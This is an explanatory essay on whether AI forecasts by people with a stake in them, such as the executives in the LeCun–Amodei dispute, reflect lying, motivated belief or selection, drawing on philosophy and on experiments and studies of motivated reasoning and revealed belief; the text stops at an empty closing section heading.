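# Lying or Believing: How to Judge AI Forecasts Made by People with a Stake in Them

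## What distinguishes a lie from a motivated belief

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) cover when systems of a given ability will arrive, how they will affect employment and how dangerous they will be. Many of the most widely quoted forecasts come from people who build the systems or invest in them. An interested forecaster is anyone who gains or loses depending on whether others believe the forecast. The term covers both a chief executive who expects AI to transform the economy within five years and a critic whose company depends on a rival approach. A stake gives listeners a reason to ask whether the speaker believes the forecast and, if so, how the speaker came to believe it, but it does not make the forecast wrong.

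Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has accused Dario Amodei of dishonesty and also of delusion. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. While LeCun was still at Meta, a user of the social network Threads asked him whether Amodei was a doomer, a hyper or both. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, LeCun replied that Amodei was a doomer who nevertheless kept working on AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work). He concluded that Amodei must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", but suggested as an alternative that Amodei had a superiority complex and was "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems".

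The two charges appeared together again in April 2026, this time over jobs. Amodei had forecast that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years (Business Today, *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’*). LeCun answered that people who present AI as different in kind from earlier technologies are "just deluded or biased by their vested interests" (Financial Express, *AI Guru Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’*). He used "deluded" again in an October 2026 interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

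These accusations conflict. If Amodei believes his warnings, he is not lying when he gives them, however poor his reasons, and if he doesn't believe them, he is not deluded. LeCun could consistently hold that Amodei is deluded about the technology and dishonest about his motives, but he did not say so. Amodei's vested interest doesn't show which accusation is right, because the same interest can lead one person to lie and another to sincerely believe the same claim. LeCun himself has a new company, AMI Labs, and has long argued that large language models, the technology Anthropic sells, are not the route to real intelligence. On jobs, though, he told the public to ignore him along with the others and listen to labour economists.

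### Lying and misleading

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, which has four conditions: a speaker makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it is true. Critics have disputed each condition, but the definition works well enough for forecasts.

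On the traditional definition, whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, not on whether the statement is true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by saying that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He believes the man is elsewhere, so he has lied, even though the comrade turns out by chance to be there. Conversely, a politician who sincerely but mistakenly reports that an enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. The same holds for AI timelines, which are forecasts of when a given level of AI will arrive. An executive who predicts AGI in 2030 while privately expecting it in 2035 has lied even if it arrives in 2030, so the arrival date alone cannot show whether a forecast was a lie.

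A speaker can also mislead without lying. In a stock example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter. Forecasters can easily do the same. Someone who thinks 2035 is the most likely date for AGI can truthfully say that it "could arrive as early as 2030" and leave the audience expecting it in 2030. That statement is not strictly strategic misreporting, which means stating a forecast one does not believe in order to influence others. Paltering is much harder when a listener asks for the most likely date, or for the probability of AGI by 2030.

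### Self-deception and motivated belief

Van Leeuwen's *Self-Deception* (2013) describes a business owner who maintains that things are picking up despite signs that her firm will fail, and who even takes out a loan. Her forecast errs in the direction that suits her, but she is acting on it, and someone who only wanted to keep up her staff's spirits would have little reason to borrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal definition, in which self-deceivers acquire and keep a false belief, against the evidence, because of some motive or emotion, and may act in ways that suggest they are partly aware of the truth.

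Philosophers have long disputed whether people deceive themselves on purpose. If self-deception works like deceiving someone else, the same person must know the truth and believe the opposite, and must also fall for a trick she knows she is playing. Some philosophers who think self-deception is intentional answer these puzzles by dividing the mind. Donald Davidson held that a person can believe both a proposition and its negation so long as the two beliefs stay apart, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* explains. Others divide the process over time. For example, an official who knows her memory is poor destroys the records of her own wrongdoing and plants innocent diary entries. A year later she reads the entries and sincerely concludes that she did nothing wrong.

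Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, rejects the comparison between self-deception and ordinary deceit. He holds that people deceive themselves if a motive biases how they treat the relevant data, this leads them to a false belief, and the data they have better support the opposite conclusion. They need not ever have believed the truth or planned anything. Wanting something to be true can lead people to dismiss contrary evidence, read it as favourable, dwell on the favourable evidence, or look only where favourable evidence is likely. Mele illustrates the last of these with a historian who hopes that Plato shared her position and combs the texts for signs of it. A researcher who hopes for early AGI could search test results in the same way.

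Davidson objected that people have no reason to slant the data unless they already see that the data count against what they want to believe. Mele answers that many biases need no such insight. For example, vivid information sways even people who have no interest in the outcome, and a desire can make some facts more vivid than others. José Luis Bermúdez raises the harder objection that people want many things to be true without coming to believe them. Mele and his followers reply that whether people come to believe them depends on which mistake would be worse for the person. A man who loves a certain chocolate demands strong evidence before he will accept that exploited farmers produce it. If he campaigned for fair trade and his credibility depended on getting this right, he would be alert to the same evidence, even if he liked the chocolate just as much. Bermúdez still holds that all these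 conditions can be present without self-deception, and Mele's side concedes that its explanation is not always complete.

The reply about which mistakes people most want to avoid also explains how someone can be biased towards an unwelcome belief. So even if nobody wants to believe that AI may kill people, those who say it have not necessarily followed the evidence. The philosophers' example is a jealous husband who convinces himself of an affair on scant evidence. He does not want it to be true, but he dreads looking a fool, so trusting his wife wrongly seems to him the worse mistake. Someone whose job is to prevent an AI disaster may weigh errors in a similar way.

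Mele's account is the safer starting point for timelines. The evidence about AGI is ambiguous enough that a person can arrive at an early date just by reading it unevenly, without ever having believed in a later one. An investigator who searches that person's private messages for signs of the later date will find none. Intentional self-deception would leave more to find, and the example of the official with the forged diary shows that it is at least conceivable.

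Mele's conditions for self-deception require the belief to be false, and nobody can yet say that about a forecast for 2035. The broader term, motivated belief, avoids this problem. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) describe people who hold beliefs partly because they value them, trading accuracy against desirability, usually without noticing. A belief may be desirable because it is comforting or because it is useful, as when confidence helps an entrepreneur persevere or convince others. A motivated belief is thus sincere but shaped by what is useful or pleasant to believe, and it may still turn out to be right. Experiments have detected such shaping in people with a stake in the outcome.

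### Speaking without a view

Some forecasts are made without concern for whether they are true, which makes them neither lies nor convictions. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that liars must think they know the truth in order to steer others away from it. The bullshitter picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, which may happen to be true, and hides his indifference to the truth. Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable wherever people must speak about more than they know, and said this happens often in public life.

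A technology executive who is asked on a conference stage when AGI will arrive may name a year without ever having worked one out. His answer is not a lie, because he has no contrary belief, and it is not a motivated belief, because he may not hold it an hour later. It is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, because he doesn't care whether it is true. LeCun mixed two categories when he dismissed the alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company reportedly withheld because of cybersecurity concerns, as "BS from self-delusion". A deluded speaker is not bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense, because he cares about the truth but has got it wrong.

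### Splitting the error

For forecasts that come as numbers, a little arithmetic separates what the speaker misstates from what the speaker misjudges. Call the forecast as stated to an audience the report, *r*. Call the forecast the speaker would give if paid only for being right the private belief, *b*. And call what an unbiased person would conclude from the speaker's evidence the evidence-based forecast, *u*. Then:

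*r* − *u* = (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *u*)

The total gap between the stated forecast, *r*, and the forecast the evidence supports, *u*, is *r* − *u* = (*r* − *b*) + (*b* − *u*), where *b* is the forecast the speaker believes. The misreporting gap, *r* − *b*, is the difference between what the speaker says and what the speaker believes. The belief gap, *b* − *u*, is the difference between what the speaker believes and what the evidence supports. The identity always holds because *b* cancels out.

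Suppose the evidence supports AGI in 2040, but the speaker believes 2035 and says 2030. The forecast is ten years earlier than the evidence supports. Five of those years are the misreporting gap (2030 − 2035 = −5), and the other five are the belief gap (2035 − 2040 = −5). If the speaker were perfectly candid, the forecast would still be five years too early.

The gap between evidence and belief can also cancel the gap between belief and statement. For example, a speaker might have evidence that supports 2035, believe 2030, and say 2035 to avoid alarming regulators. The stated date matches the evidence only because five years of dishonesty offset five years of misjudgement. A reasonable-sounding forecast therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster is honest.

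Defining *b* by payment for accuracy helps with the difficult cases above. The executive on the stage had no settled view, but he would presumably form one if his money depended on it. That view could be far from his casual answer even though he never lied. If a person's mind is divided in the way Davidson describes, *b* is the belief that would determine their answer if they were paid only for accuracy. Some philosophers think that self-deceivers' beliefs are indeterminate. If so, a self-deceiver's *b* would be a range of years at best.

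In practice an outsider hears only *r* and has to infer both *b* and *u*. Inferring *u* is especially hard when the speaker has evidence that the public lacks, such as the results of unreleased models. The error measured here is distance from the evidence, not from the eventual outcome. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) attributes the failed forecasts of builders and planners to delusion, deception or bad luck, and a sound AI forecast can also fail through bad luck.

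Infrastructure forecasts can be far too optimistic. Across 44 urban rail projects, on average, construction cost 45 per cent more than forecast and passenger numbers were half the forecast. Some optimistic forecasts are deceptive. The premier of New South Wales publicised a low, politically convenient budget of seven million Australian dollars for the Sydney Opera House, which cost 102 million. Others are honest errors, which people can make even without a stake in the forecast. Psychology students asked for realistic estimates of when they would finish their theses were on average 22 days too optimistic. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors treat the two explanations as compatible, and a belief gap in an AI forecast may likewise reflect both motive and plain misjudgement.

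### Selection

A set of forecasts can also be biased when nobody lies and nobody's stake has changed their mind. This happens through selection, in which people who already hold a view enter, or keep, the jobs that reward it. Suppose a hundred researchers with the same evidence and nothing to gain make honest forecasts for AGI that run from 2030 to 2050 and centre on 2040. A company then sets out to build AGI within a few years. Those who expect it around 2030 apply, and those who expect it in 2050 find other work. A journalist who calls the company hears 2030 from everyone, though they all held that view before they had a stake in it.

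LeCun overlooks this possibility when he argues on Threads that it is suspicious for a man who fears AGI to be building it. Someone who concluded early on that AI would be powerful and dangerous might start a company that puts safety first for that reason, without lying or having formed the belief because of the job. Whether this is true of Amodei depends on what he thought before he ran a company. Selection also does not show that the view is mistaken. Companies hire people partly for what they know, and if those people have better evidence, their early dates may be right. The record of who held which view, and when, is relevant to both points.

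One person can show all of these biases together. Suppose the speaker who says 2030 when his evidence supports 2040 already expected 2037 when he joined his company. Working there moved his belief to 2035, with no new evidence. Of the ten years of error, three predate the job, his stake in the company added two, and lying added the other five. Calling him a liar is correct but explains only half of the error, so it is more useful to ask how much of it comes from each source.

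How far to discount a forecast, and whether to press the speaker for a better one, depend on whether the error comes from misreporting, motivated belief or selection. If most of it is misreporting, the speaker has a better forecast than the one they gave, and it is worth trying to get it. If most of it is belief, a frank conversation will produce much the same number. If it comes from selection, agreement among ten colleagues adds little evidence, because the company probably would not have hired people who disagreed.

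Readers also have to decide what to hold the speaker responsible for. A liar has wronged those who trusted him. Philosophers disagree about whether self-deceivers are responsible for their beliefs, though some point out that self-deceivers make choices along the way, such as looking for flaws only in unwelcome evidence. Someone who held the view before there was any money in it may have done nothing worse than make a mistake.

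## How a stake in the outcome changes what people believe

A stake cannot change what the evidence supports. If it widens the belief gap, *b* − *u*, it does so by biasing how people handle evidence, in the ways Mele describes. Small biases in how they search for, check and interpret evidence can add up to a large error.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030. Ten new test results come out, five favouring the early date and five counting against it, and each is strong enough to double or halve the odds. Someone who read all ten fairly would still say 50 per cent. The researcher owns shares in an AI company and mostly reads about its successes, so she misses one of the unfavourable results, which raises her estimate to 67 per cent. She then looks closely at another unfavourable result and discards it because of a weakness in the method, though she would have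 found similar weaknesses in the favourable results had she looked. Her estimate is now 80 per cent. She then counts a borderline failure as a success and reaches 94 per cent. She has not lied to anyone, and she could defend each step to a colleague.

Experimenters have found much smaller shifts than this, and some of the steps have better support than others. The evidence on uneven scrutiny is mixed. Some experimenters found that people give good news about their own ability more weight than bad news, but others failed to reproduce the result or found the opposite, as Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Strategically delusional*. Selective search and convenient interpretation have firmer support, mostly from experiments in which people had to persuade someone.

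### Believing in order to persuade

Comfort alone is a weak explanation of why motivated beliefs are so common, because wrong beliefs lead to harmful mistakes. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, and he and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the theory in 2011. A liar has to keep in mind both what he believes and what he wants others to believe. The effort can show, for instance when he is slow to produce arguments. Someone who believes his own claim avoids both the effort and the signs of it. On this theory, a founder's need to convince investors shapes his view before he could decide whether to exaggerate it.

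The theory that people deceive themselves in order to persuade others depends on listeners noticing when a speaker doesn't believe what he is saying. In laboratory studies, people detect lies only slightly better than chance, which would give speakers little reason to deceive themselves. The theory's defenders reply that people may do better outside the laboratory, where they deal with spouses, recruiters and loan officers. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue instead that people reason mainly to produce arguments for others, and convince themselves as a by-product. Under both theories, speakers believe what they say. But if Mercier and Sperber are right, an unpaid campaigner against AI who spends years collecting arguments for one side is also at risk of convincing himself, even if believing those arguments doesn't help him persuade anyone.

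### Paying for the true belief

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) reports two experiments that tested Trivers's theory on 688 people in Munich. In the main experiment, 288 people spent ten minutes on an intelligence test of visual puzzles. The experimenters divided them into anonymous groups of four and paid a small reward to the two best scorers in each group, but kept the results secret until the end. Half the participants then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing others, in short face-to-face meetings, that they had scored in the top two. The other half heard nothing about the meetings. Everyone then stated in private how likely they thought they were to be in the top two.

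People who are about to boast for money might already exaggerate when asked an ordinary question about their beliefs. The experimenters therefore used paid belief elicitation, which sets payments so that a person's true private belief is the most profitable answer. Each participant could win €3 either by betting on being in the top two or by playing a lottery with a known chance of winning. Participants named the chance at which they would find the two equally attractive, and the computer then drew a probability at random. If it was higher than the participant's number, the participant played the lottery at the drawn probability, and if it was lower, the participant kept the bet.

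Suppose she privately puts her chance at 60 per cent but says 80. If the computer draws 70, she keeps a bet that she thinks has a 60 per cent chance and misses a lottery with a 70 per cent chance. Understating also hurts her: if she says 40 and the computer draws 50, she gets the lottery and loses the better bet. If the computer is equally likely to draw any probability, her chance of the prize is *rb* + (1 − *r*²)/2, where *r* is what she reports and *b* is what she believes. The first term covers draws below her number, when she keeps the bet, and the second covers draws above it. Her chance is highest when *r* equals *b*, and any other report lowers it by (*r* − *b*)²/2. The experimenters also promised that no other participant would see her answer, so she could not gain by using it to impress anyone.

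Payment for accuracy thus removes the reason for a misreporting gap, *r* − *b*, but it does not show what the evidence supports. To address that, the experimenters split the participants at random. The two halves should have had much the same evidence about their performance, so any difference in their average beliefs came from the prospect of persuading someone.

Participants who expected to persuade others put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0 per cent on average, against 57.8 per cent for the rest. Exactly half of all participants were in a top two, so both groups were too confident on average. The difference of 4.2 points was no longer statistically significant at the usual level when one participant who had answered 5 per cent was left out. In a second experiment with 400 people, the difference was larger, at 60.8 against 54.4 per cent. Across both experiments, the prospect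 of persuading others raised private confidence by about six points.

The experimenters also tested whether confidence helps people to persuade. Before the meetings, they showed each participant a randomly drawn coloured ball as a hint. The ball was black with a probability of 75 per cent for someone in the top two and 25 per cent for anyone else. Some people got the wrong colour by luck, so the experimenters could compare equally good performers whose confidence differed by chance. Each participant then said a single sentence to each "employer", stating a probability of being in the top two. The employers were the participants who had not known about the meetings, and they earned money for judging correctly. For every extra point of private confidence, employers rated a participant about 0.3 points higher. Part of this came from the probability the participant stated, but part apparently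 came from manner, because private confidence still made a difference after the analysis allowed for the stated probability.

Together, the two results imply a small benefit from self-deception, since six extra points of confidence would raise an employer's rating by about two points. The researchers also taught some employers to spot lies, expecting confidence to matter more with them. But very few participants in those sessions happened to draw a misleading ball, so the results are hard to interpret. The experiment therefore leaves the part of Trivers's theory about visible signs of lying largely untested. The follow-up experiment tested for other motives, such as a wish to feel less guilty about lying or to appear consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence of them.

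### Choosing the evidence

The Munich participants had only their memory of the test to go on when they first stated their beliefs. Soldà, von Hippel and their colleagues let some people choose what to find out. They recruited 600 Americans online for a 30-question general-knowledge test. Half of them wrote an essay to convince reviewers that they had done well, and then estimated their own results, with rewards for the most accurate estimates. The other half made their estimates first.

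People who had begun by persuading thought they had 23.2 answers right, against 22.5 for the others, though the two groups had done almost equally well. Both groups underestimated their scores, so the persuaders' estimates were more accurate. But both groups overestimated the share of people they had beaten, the persuaders by 23 percentage points and the others by 19, so the same motive made this belief less accurate.

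About a third of the online participants could choose ten of their own answers to check before doing either task. Those about to write the essay chose questions of which they had answered 80 per cent correctly, which was a fair sample of their answers. Those about to estimate their score, who were rewarded for accuracy, chose harder questions, of which they had answered 67 per cent correctly, presumably because they learned more from checking answers they were unsure of. When this part was repeated in a laboratory with 100 students, those about to write the essay did choose flattering questions, on which they had done 12 points better than on the whole test.

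Both samples support the claim that a motive to persuade changes what people look at, but the evidence that this search then changes belief is weaker. Soldà and colleagues expected the persuaders' extra confidence to grow when people could choose their feedback, but found no clear sign that it did. Their estimates of how much search affected belief, and how much belief affected the reviewers, assume that the order of the tasks mattered only through the step in question, which they call a restrictive assumption. The persuaders had also just written an essay praising their own performance, and some may have wanted to stay consistent with it. In Munich, however, participants stated their beliefs before trying to persuade anyone.

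### Knowing one's side before reading the case

A 1995 bargaining experiment by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues shows that a stake affects people's beliefs more when they know about it before they see the evidence. The researchers gave pairs of people the materials of a fictitious lawsuit to settle between them, and paid for accurate answers about what the judge would award and what a fair settlement would be. Some participants learned which side they would represent before they read the case, and others learned it only afterwards. Those who knew their side before reading disagreed more with their opponents on both questions.

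All the negotiators knew their side by the time they answered, so wanting to win cannot by itself explain the difference. Those who knew their side before reading the materials evidently read them differently. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which reviews such experiments, reports that a later replication found an effect about half the size of the original, but still sizeable.

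The same order effect appears among advisers. In *Bribing the Self*, Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) asked people to recommend one of two investments to a client, with a commission that depended on their choice. Advisers who learned about the commission before evaluating the investments were more likely to give biased advice than those who learned about it afterwards. According to the review by Schwardmann and colleagues, the timing changed the share of advisers who thought the client would prefer the investment that paid them by 34 percentage points, although advisers weren't paid for answering this accurately. An adviser who has already judged one investment to be better presumably finds it harder to change that judgement without noticing why.

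In another advice experiment in the same review, advisers who earned a commission for recommending an asset were 17 percentage points more likely to buy it for themselves, so they were doing more than repeating a sales pitch. Some real financial advisers also invest their own money in the funds they are paid to sell.

A researcher who holds shares in a company while reading its new model's test results is like the negotiators who knew their side from the start. Someone who worked out a timeline before having any stake is closer to those who read the case before learning their side. A stake acquired later can still affect how that person reads new evidence, but they formed their initial judgement without it.

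### Debaters who draw their side by lot

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. Organisers announced a motion, randomly assigned teams to argue for or against it, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate began, the researchers asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true. For a motion regretting the European Union's freedom of movement, one statement was that more than 35 per cent of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. The researchers also asked how likely it was that teams arguing for the motion would win at least half of the parallel debates in other rooms. Because this excluded the debater's own room, the answers measured confidence in the case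 and not in the debater's own skill.

The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued 19 motions. Before they knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, they differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and by 5.9 points on who would win. Debaters whose politics matched the motion differed from the others by only 4.6 points on the facts, so the randomly assigned side affected factual beliefs more than political outlook did. The assigned side had no clear effect on how debaters divided money between two charities before the debate.

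An hour of argument did not remove the differences. At the online tournaments, debaters could name more arguments for the other side after the debates than before (3.5 on average, up from 2.8). But the difference on the facts shrank only slightly, to 5.1 points, and debaters' confidence in their own side did not fall. On the second day of the online tournaments, the difference on the facts was still 80 per cent as large as it had been just after the debates.

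Preparation explains part of the effect. Debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and the researchers estimate that this imbalance accounts for 44 per cent of the gap in confidence but only 14 per cent of the gap on the facts. Debaters apparently did not allow for having searched mostly on one side. This fits Mercier and Sperber's account, though the researchers say they cannot distinguish it from Trivers's with their data. Debaters whose views happened to suit the side they drew got slightly higher marks, which is weak evidence that believing one's side helps.

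### Priors, small stakes and modest effects

Apparent overconfidence can also come from sound reasoning. Suppose half the candidates for an exam are skilled and always pass, while the other half pass half the time. Three quarters of all candidates pass, and each candidate who passes should conclude that they have a two in three chance of being skilled. Most candidates then rightly think they are probably in the better half. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) acknowledge in the working-paper version of their article that some earlier evidence of overconfidence doesn't rule out this explanation. Similarly, two forecasters who began with different assumptions about how hard it is to build AGI can read the same results differently without any motive to do so.

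Random assignment answers this objection because it gives each side the same mix of prior beliefs. Tournaments also answer a subtler objection, which Tappin and colleagues raised in 2019. People told to argue for a position may assume that the experimenter chose it because it is correct, and reasonably move towards it. Debaters know that the organisers assign sides by lot, so they have no reason to treat their assignment as evidence that their side is right. Chief executives, however, are not assigned to AI companies at random. The experiments establish that a stake can change beliefs, but not whether it has done so in a particular executive.

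People might drop convenient beliefs if errors cost them more than the small sums in these experiments. At the online tournaments, Schwardmann and colleagues randomly varied the prize for accurate answers between €5 and €50. The larger prize did not reduce the gap in factual beliefs, and the estimate for confidence was too imprecise to show whether that gap shrank. Debaters won the prize slightly less often than adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side. The researchers estimated that this cost debaters about €2 even with the larger prize. No experiment comes close to the stakes for a chief executive, whose forecast may help to raise billions. Stakes that high could strengthen convenient beliefs or weaken them, because an executive who plans the company's spending around a date also loses heavily if it is wrong.

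The payment rules used to elicit beliefs reward honesty in theory, but economists still debate whether people respond to them honestly in practice. An experimenter who paid for accurate forecasts about AGI in 2035 would also have to wait until 2035 to score them, and any prize the experimenter could afford would be tiny compared with the value of a founder's shares.

The effects are also modest. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that the effects they found were about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory work. They suggest that laboratory researchers may have picked unusually divisive topics and that journals may have favoured striking results. A shift of seven points would not turn someone who thinks AGI by 2030 unlikely into someone who expects it. But the debaters had only 15 minutes to prepare and would drop their side within hours. Years of arguing for the same company might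 have a larger effect, or the effect might level off quickly. Schwardmann and colleagues leave this question open.

Expertise gives only partial protection. Among debaters with more than the median years of experience, the gap in beliefs about the facts was less than half as large as among the others, but the gap in confidence about which side would win was the same. Senior AI researchers may similarly be accurate about a particular test result and still overrate the case for their own company's approach.

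### When belief bends most

In theory, people can more easily believe what suits them when the evidence is ambiguous, but the direct evidence for this is limited. Schwardmann and van der Weele expect overconfidence to be most common where ability is hard to measure, competition is fierce and success depends on persuading people. Those conditions fit a company raising money to build AGI, and AGI forecasters have extra freedom because they can also choose what counts as AGI. However, Soldà and colleagues found no clear sign that more freedom over the evidence made people more confident. At the debating competitions, the effect varied widely between motions. For factual beliefs, it was more than three times the average on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism. The study did not establish which features of a topic produced the large effects.

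Late feedback should make the problem worse. Someone who predicts next month's sales soon has to explain any mistake, but a founder who predicts AGI in 2035 gets investors' money this year and is corrected a decade later, if at all. None of these experiments varied the delay, so this is an inference from the incentives. Prompt feedback doesn't fully solve the problem either, since researchers have found that managers misremember past feedback on their performance in ways that keep them overconfident.

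People whose colleagues all agree with them lose the chance to be corrected. At the tournaments, debaters often had to argue against their own politics, and after an hour's debate the effect of political outlook on factual beliefs had fallen from 4.6 points to 1.4. The gap between the assigned sides mostly remained after that hour, while debaters kept defending their side. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing for their position. An employee who argues for early AGI every working day, among colleagues who argue the same, gets that reinforcement without having to answer an opposing team.

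People without a side seem to see the bias more easily. The online adjudicators predicted that the two sides would differ by 10.5 points on the facts, and the actual difference was 7.8. Their prediction of the difference in confidence was within a point. An AI company whose staff all hold shares has to ask outsiders if it wants a forecast judged by people without a stake.

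## First check: does the forecaster act on the forecast?

Outside the laboratory, people make decisions that benefit them only if a forecast is right, and these can reveal what they believe, as the paid bets did in Munich. If a forecaster risks her own money on her forecast when nobody is watching, she probably believes it, and the misreporting gap, *r* − *b*, is small.

*The economics of faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2016) provides an unusually clean case. It studied members of a religious group that wrongly expected the world to end on 21 May 2011. A believer who won an ordinary bet could never collect, so the researchers offered prizes payable before or after that date and varied the amounts. Money due after 21 May is worthless to a believer, but someone who only claims to believe would wait for a large enough prize. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The demand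 for religious beliefs and the economics of faith* (2016), reports that the members' beliefs were extreme and sincere, and that changing the prices did not affect them.

To apply the check elsewhere, an investigator finds a private decision that pays only if the forecast is right, and works out what a believer and a liar would each do. The investigator then compares the forecaster's conduct with that of similar people who have no special knowledge and no stake in the forecast. This control group is necessary because people buy, sell and save for many reasons unrelated to forecasts.

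Suppose a decision costs $30,000 and returns $100,000 if the forecast comes true and nothing otherwise. A believer who gives the forecast a 60 per cent chance expects to get back $60,000 and goes ahead. A liar who privately gives it 10 per cent expects $10,000 and does not. Now suppose the decision also impresses customers, which is worth $25,000 to either of them. The liar expects $35,000 in all and goes ahead too, so an outsider can no longer tell them apart. In general, the decision is worth making when

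*bG* + *s* + *e* > *c*

Here *b* is the person's private probability that the forecast is right, *G* is the gain if it is, *s* is what the person gains by persuading others with the decision, *e* is any other benefit, such as enjoyment, and *c* is the cost. An outsider can learn about *b* only if *s* and *e* are small or the outsider can allow for them. A control group helps the outsider allow for *e*, since other people enjoy the same things, but not for *s*, because the people in it have nobody to persuade.

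### Mortgage traders and their own homes

After US house prices collapsed in 2007–2009, many people concluded that Wall Street had seen the crash coming and sold mortgage investments anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014) by looking at what people who worked in mortgage securities did with their own homes. They sampled names from the registration list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, until they had 400 people with usable records. They gave extra weight to firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and AIG. Most of the people sampled were vice presidents or managing directors who bought and sold securities made from pools of mortgages. The researchers chose this level because these people had to understand what the securities were worth, and because the emails that later came out in lawsuits,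 in which bankers called such products garbage, rarely came from top executives. They used public records to find which homes each person owned, bought and sold between 2000 and 2010.

The first control group was 400 analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar firms, and their incomes also rose in the boom. This matters because a big bonus can let someone buy a house whatever they expect house prices to do. The second group was 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law, matched to the mortgage managers by age and place of work.

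Cheng and colleagues looked for two signs that the managers knew about the bubble. A manager who could time the market would have sold a home, or moved to a cheaper one, in 2004–2006. This is a demanding test, since moving is expensive and a person can recognise a bubble without knowing when it will burst. A manager who was merely cautious would have avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one, and not buying costs nothing. The study excluded first homes because people tend to buy those when their stage of life requires it.

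The managers showed neither sign. In 2005 they sold homes without replacing them at a rate of 24 per 1,000 homeowners, against 44 for the analysts and 60 for the lawyers. They bought second homes or traded up at a rate of 121 per 1,000, against 70 for the analysts and 82 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and for already owning several homes, this second rate was higher than the analysts' by 68 per 1,000, which was highly significant, and higher than the lawyers' by 37, which could have been chance. So the managers were no more cautious than either group, and in 2005 they were bolder than the analysts.

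The gap was widest where the bubble was largest. Home prices in Los Angeles rose by more than 170 per cent between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by over 40 per cent, a far bigger swing than in New York. Among homeowners in Southern California, managers made 218 more purchases per 1,000 people a year than analysts in 2004–2005, compared with 55 more around New York. The Californian comparison is based on only 52 people.

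The managers also lost money by trading homes. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's record with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000. By the end of 2010, trading had cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it had cost the analysts. Managers on the selling side of the business did about six points worse than those on the buying side. The sellers would have been the most likely to knowingly pass on bad investments, yet they did worst with their own property. The managers did sell somewhat more homes in 2007 and 2008, but those sales came mainly from people who had lost their jobs, so they are weak evidence that the managers saw the crash coming.

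### Did they just want the houses?

People buy houses to live in and to show off, as well as to make money. Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* reported that several people who were certain of a crash bought expensive homes anyway. John Paulson, whose fund bet hundreds of millions of dollars against the housing market, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, another investor who bet on the crash, bought an apartment on Park Avenue for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman Brothers failed. He never lived in it and sold it for just over $5 million.

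Cheng and colleagues anticipated the objection that the managers may have bought houses simply to enjoy them. Analysts and lawyers enjoy large houses too, so enjoyment alone would not explain why the managers bought more. A manager who foresaw the crash would also have expected his own bonuses to dry up, and should have bought a more modest house for his income. But the average home the managers bought cost 3.2 times their income before the boom and 3.4 times during it, while the analysts' ratio went from 2.9 to 3.1. The income figures come from mortgage applications and probably understate pay, so this evidence is rough. The managers also did not enjoy the houses for long, since in 2007 and 2008 they sold homes bought during the boom at a much higher rate than either control group. Their second homes were no farther away than the analysts' but were more often condominiums, which suggests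 that they meant to rent some of them out.

Paulson's townhouse is a poor counterexample for the group. He stood to make a fortune if prices fell, so he could easily afford to lose money on the house. For a mid-level manager without such a bet, a home was a large part of the family's wealth. But Fortune's list does show that a single purchase proves little. Even in 2005, at least seven in eight of the homeowning managers neither bought a second home nor traded up, so the difference in belief appears only when hundreds of people are compared.

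Fortune also took the study to mean that the managers could not have known how bad the subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) were. Cheng and colleagues make no such claim. The managers were not subprime borrowers themselves, and one could know that the loans he was packaging would fail while still expecting prices in his own suburb to hold. Their home purchases are evidence about whether they expected a general crash, but don't show whether they lied about particular securities. The researchers also could not see everything the managers owned. Some might have hedged by betting against homebuilders' shares, although such bets are costly and track the price of any one house poorly.

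### Advisers who took their own advice

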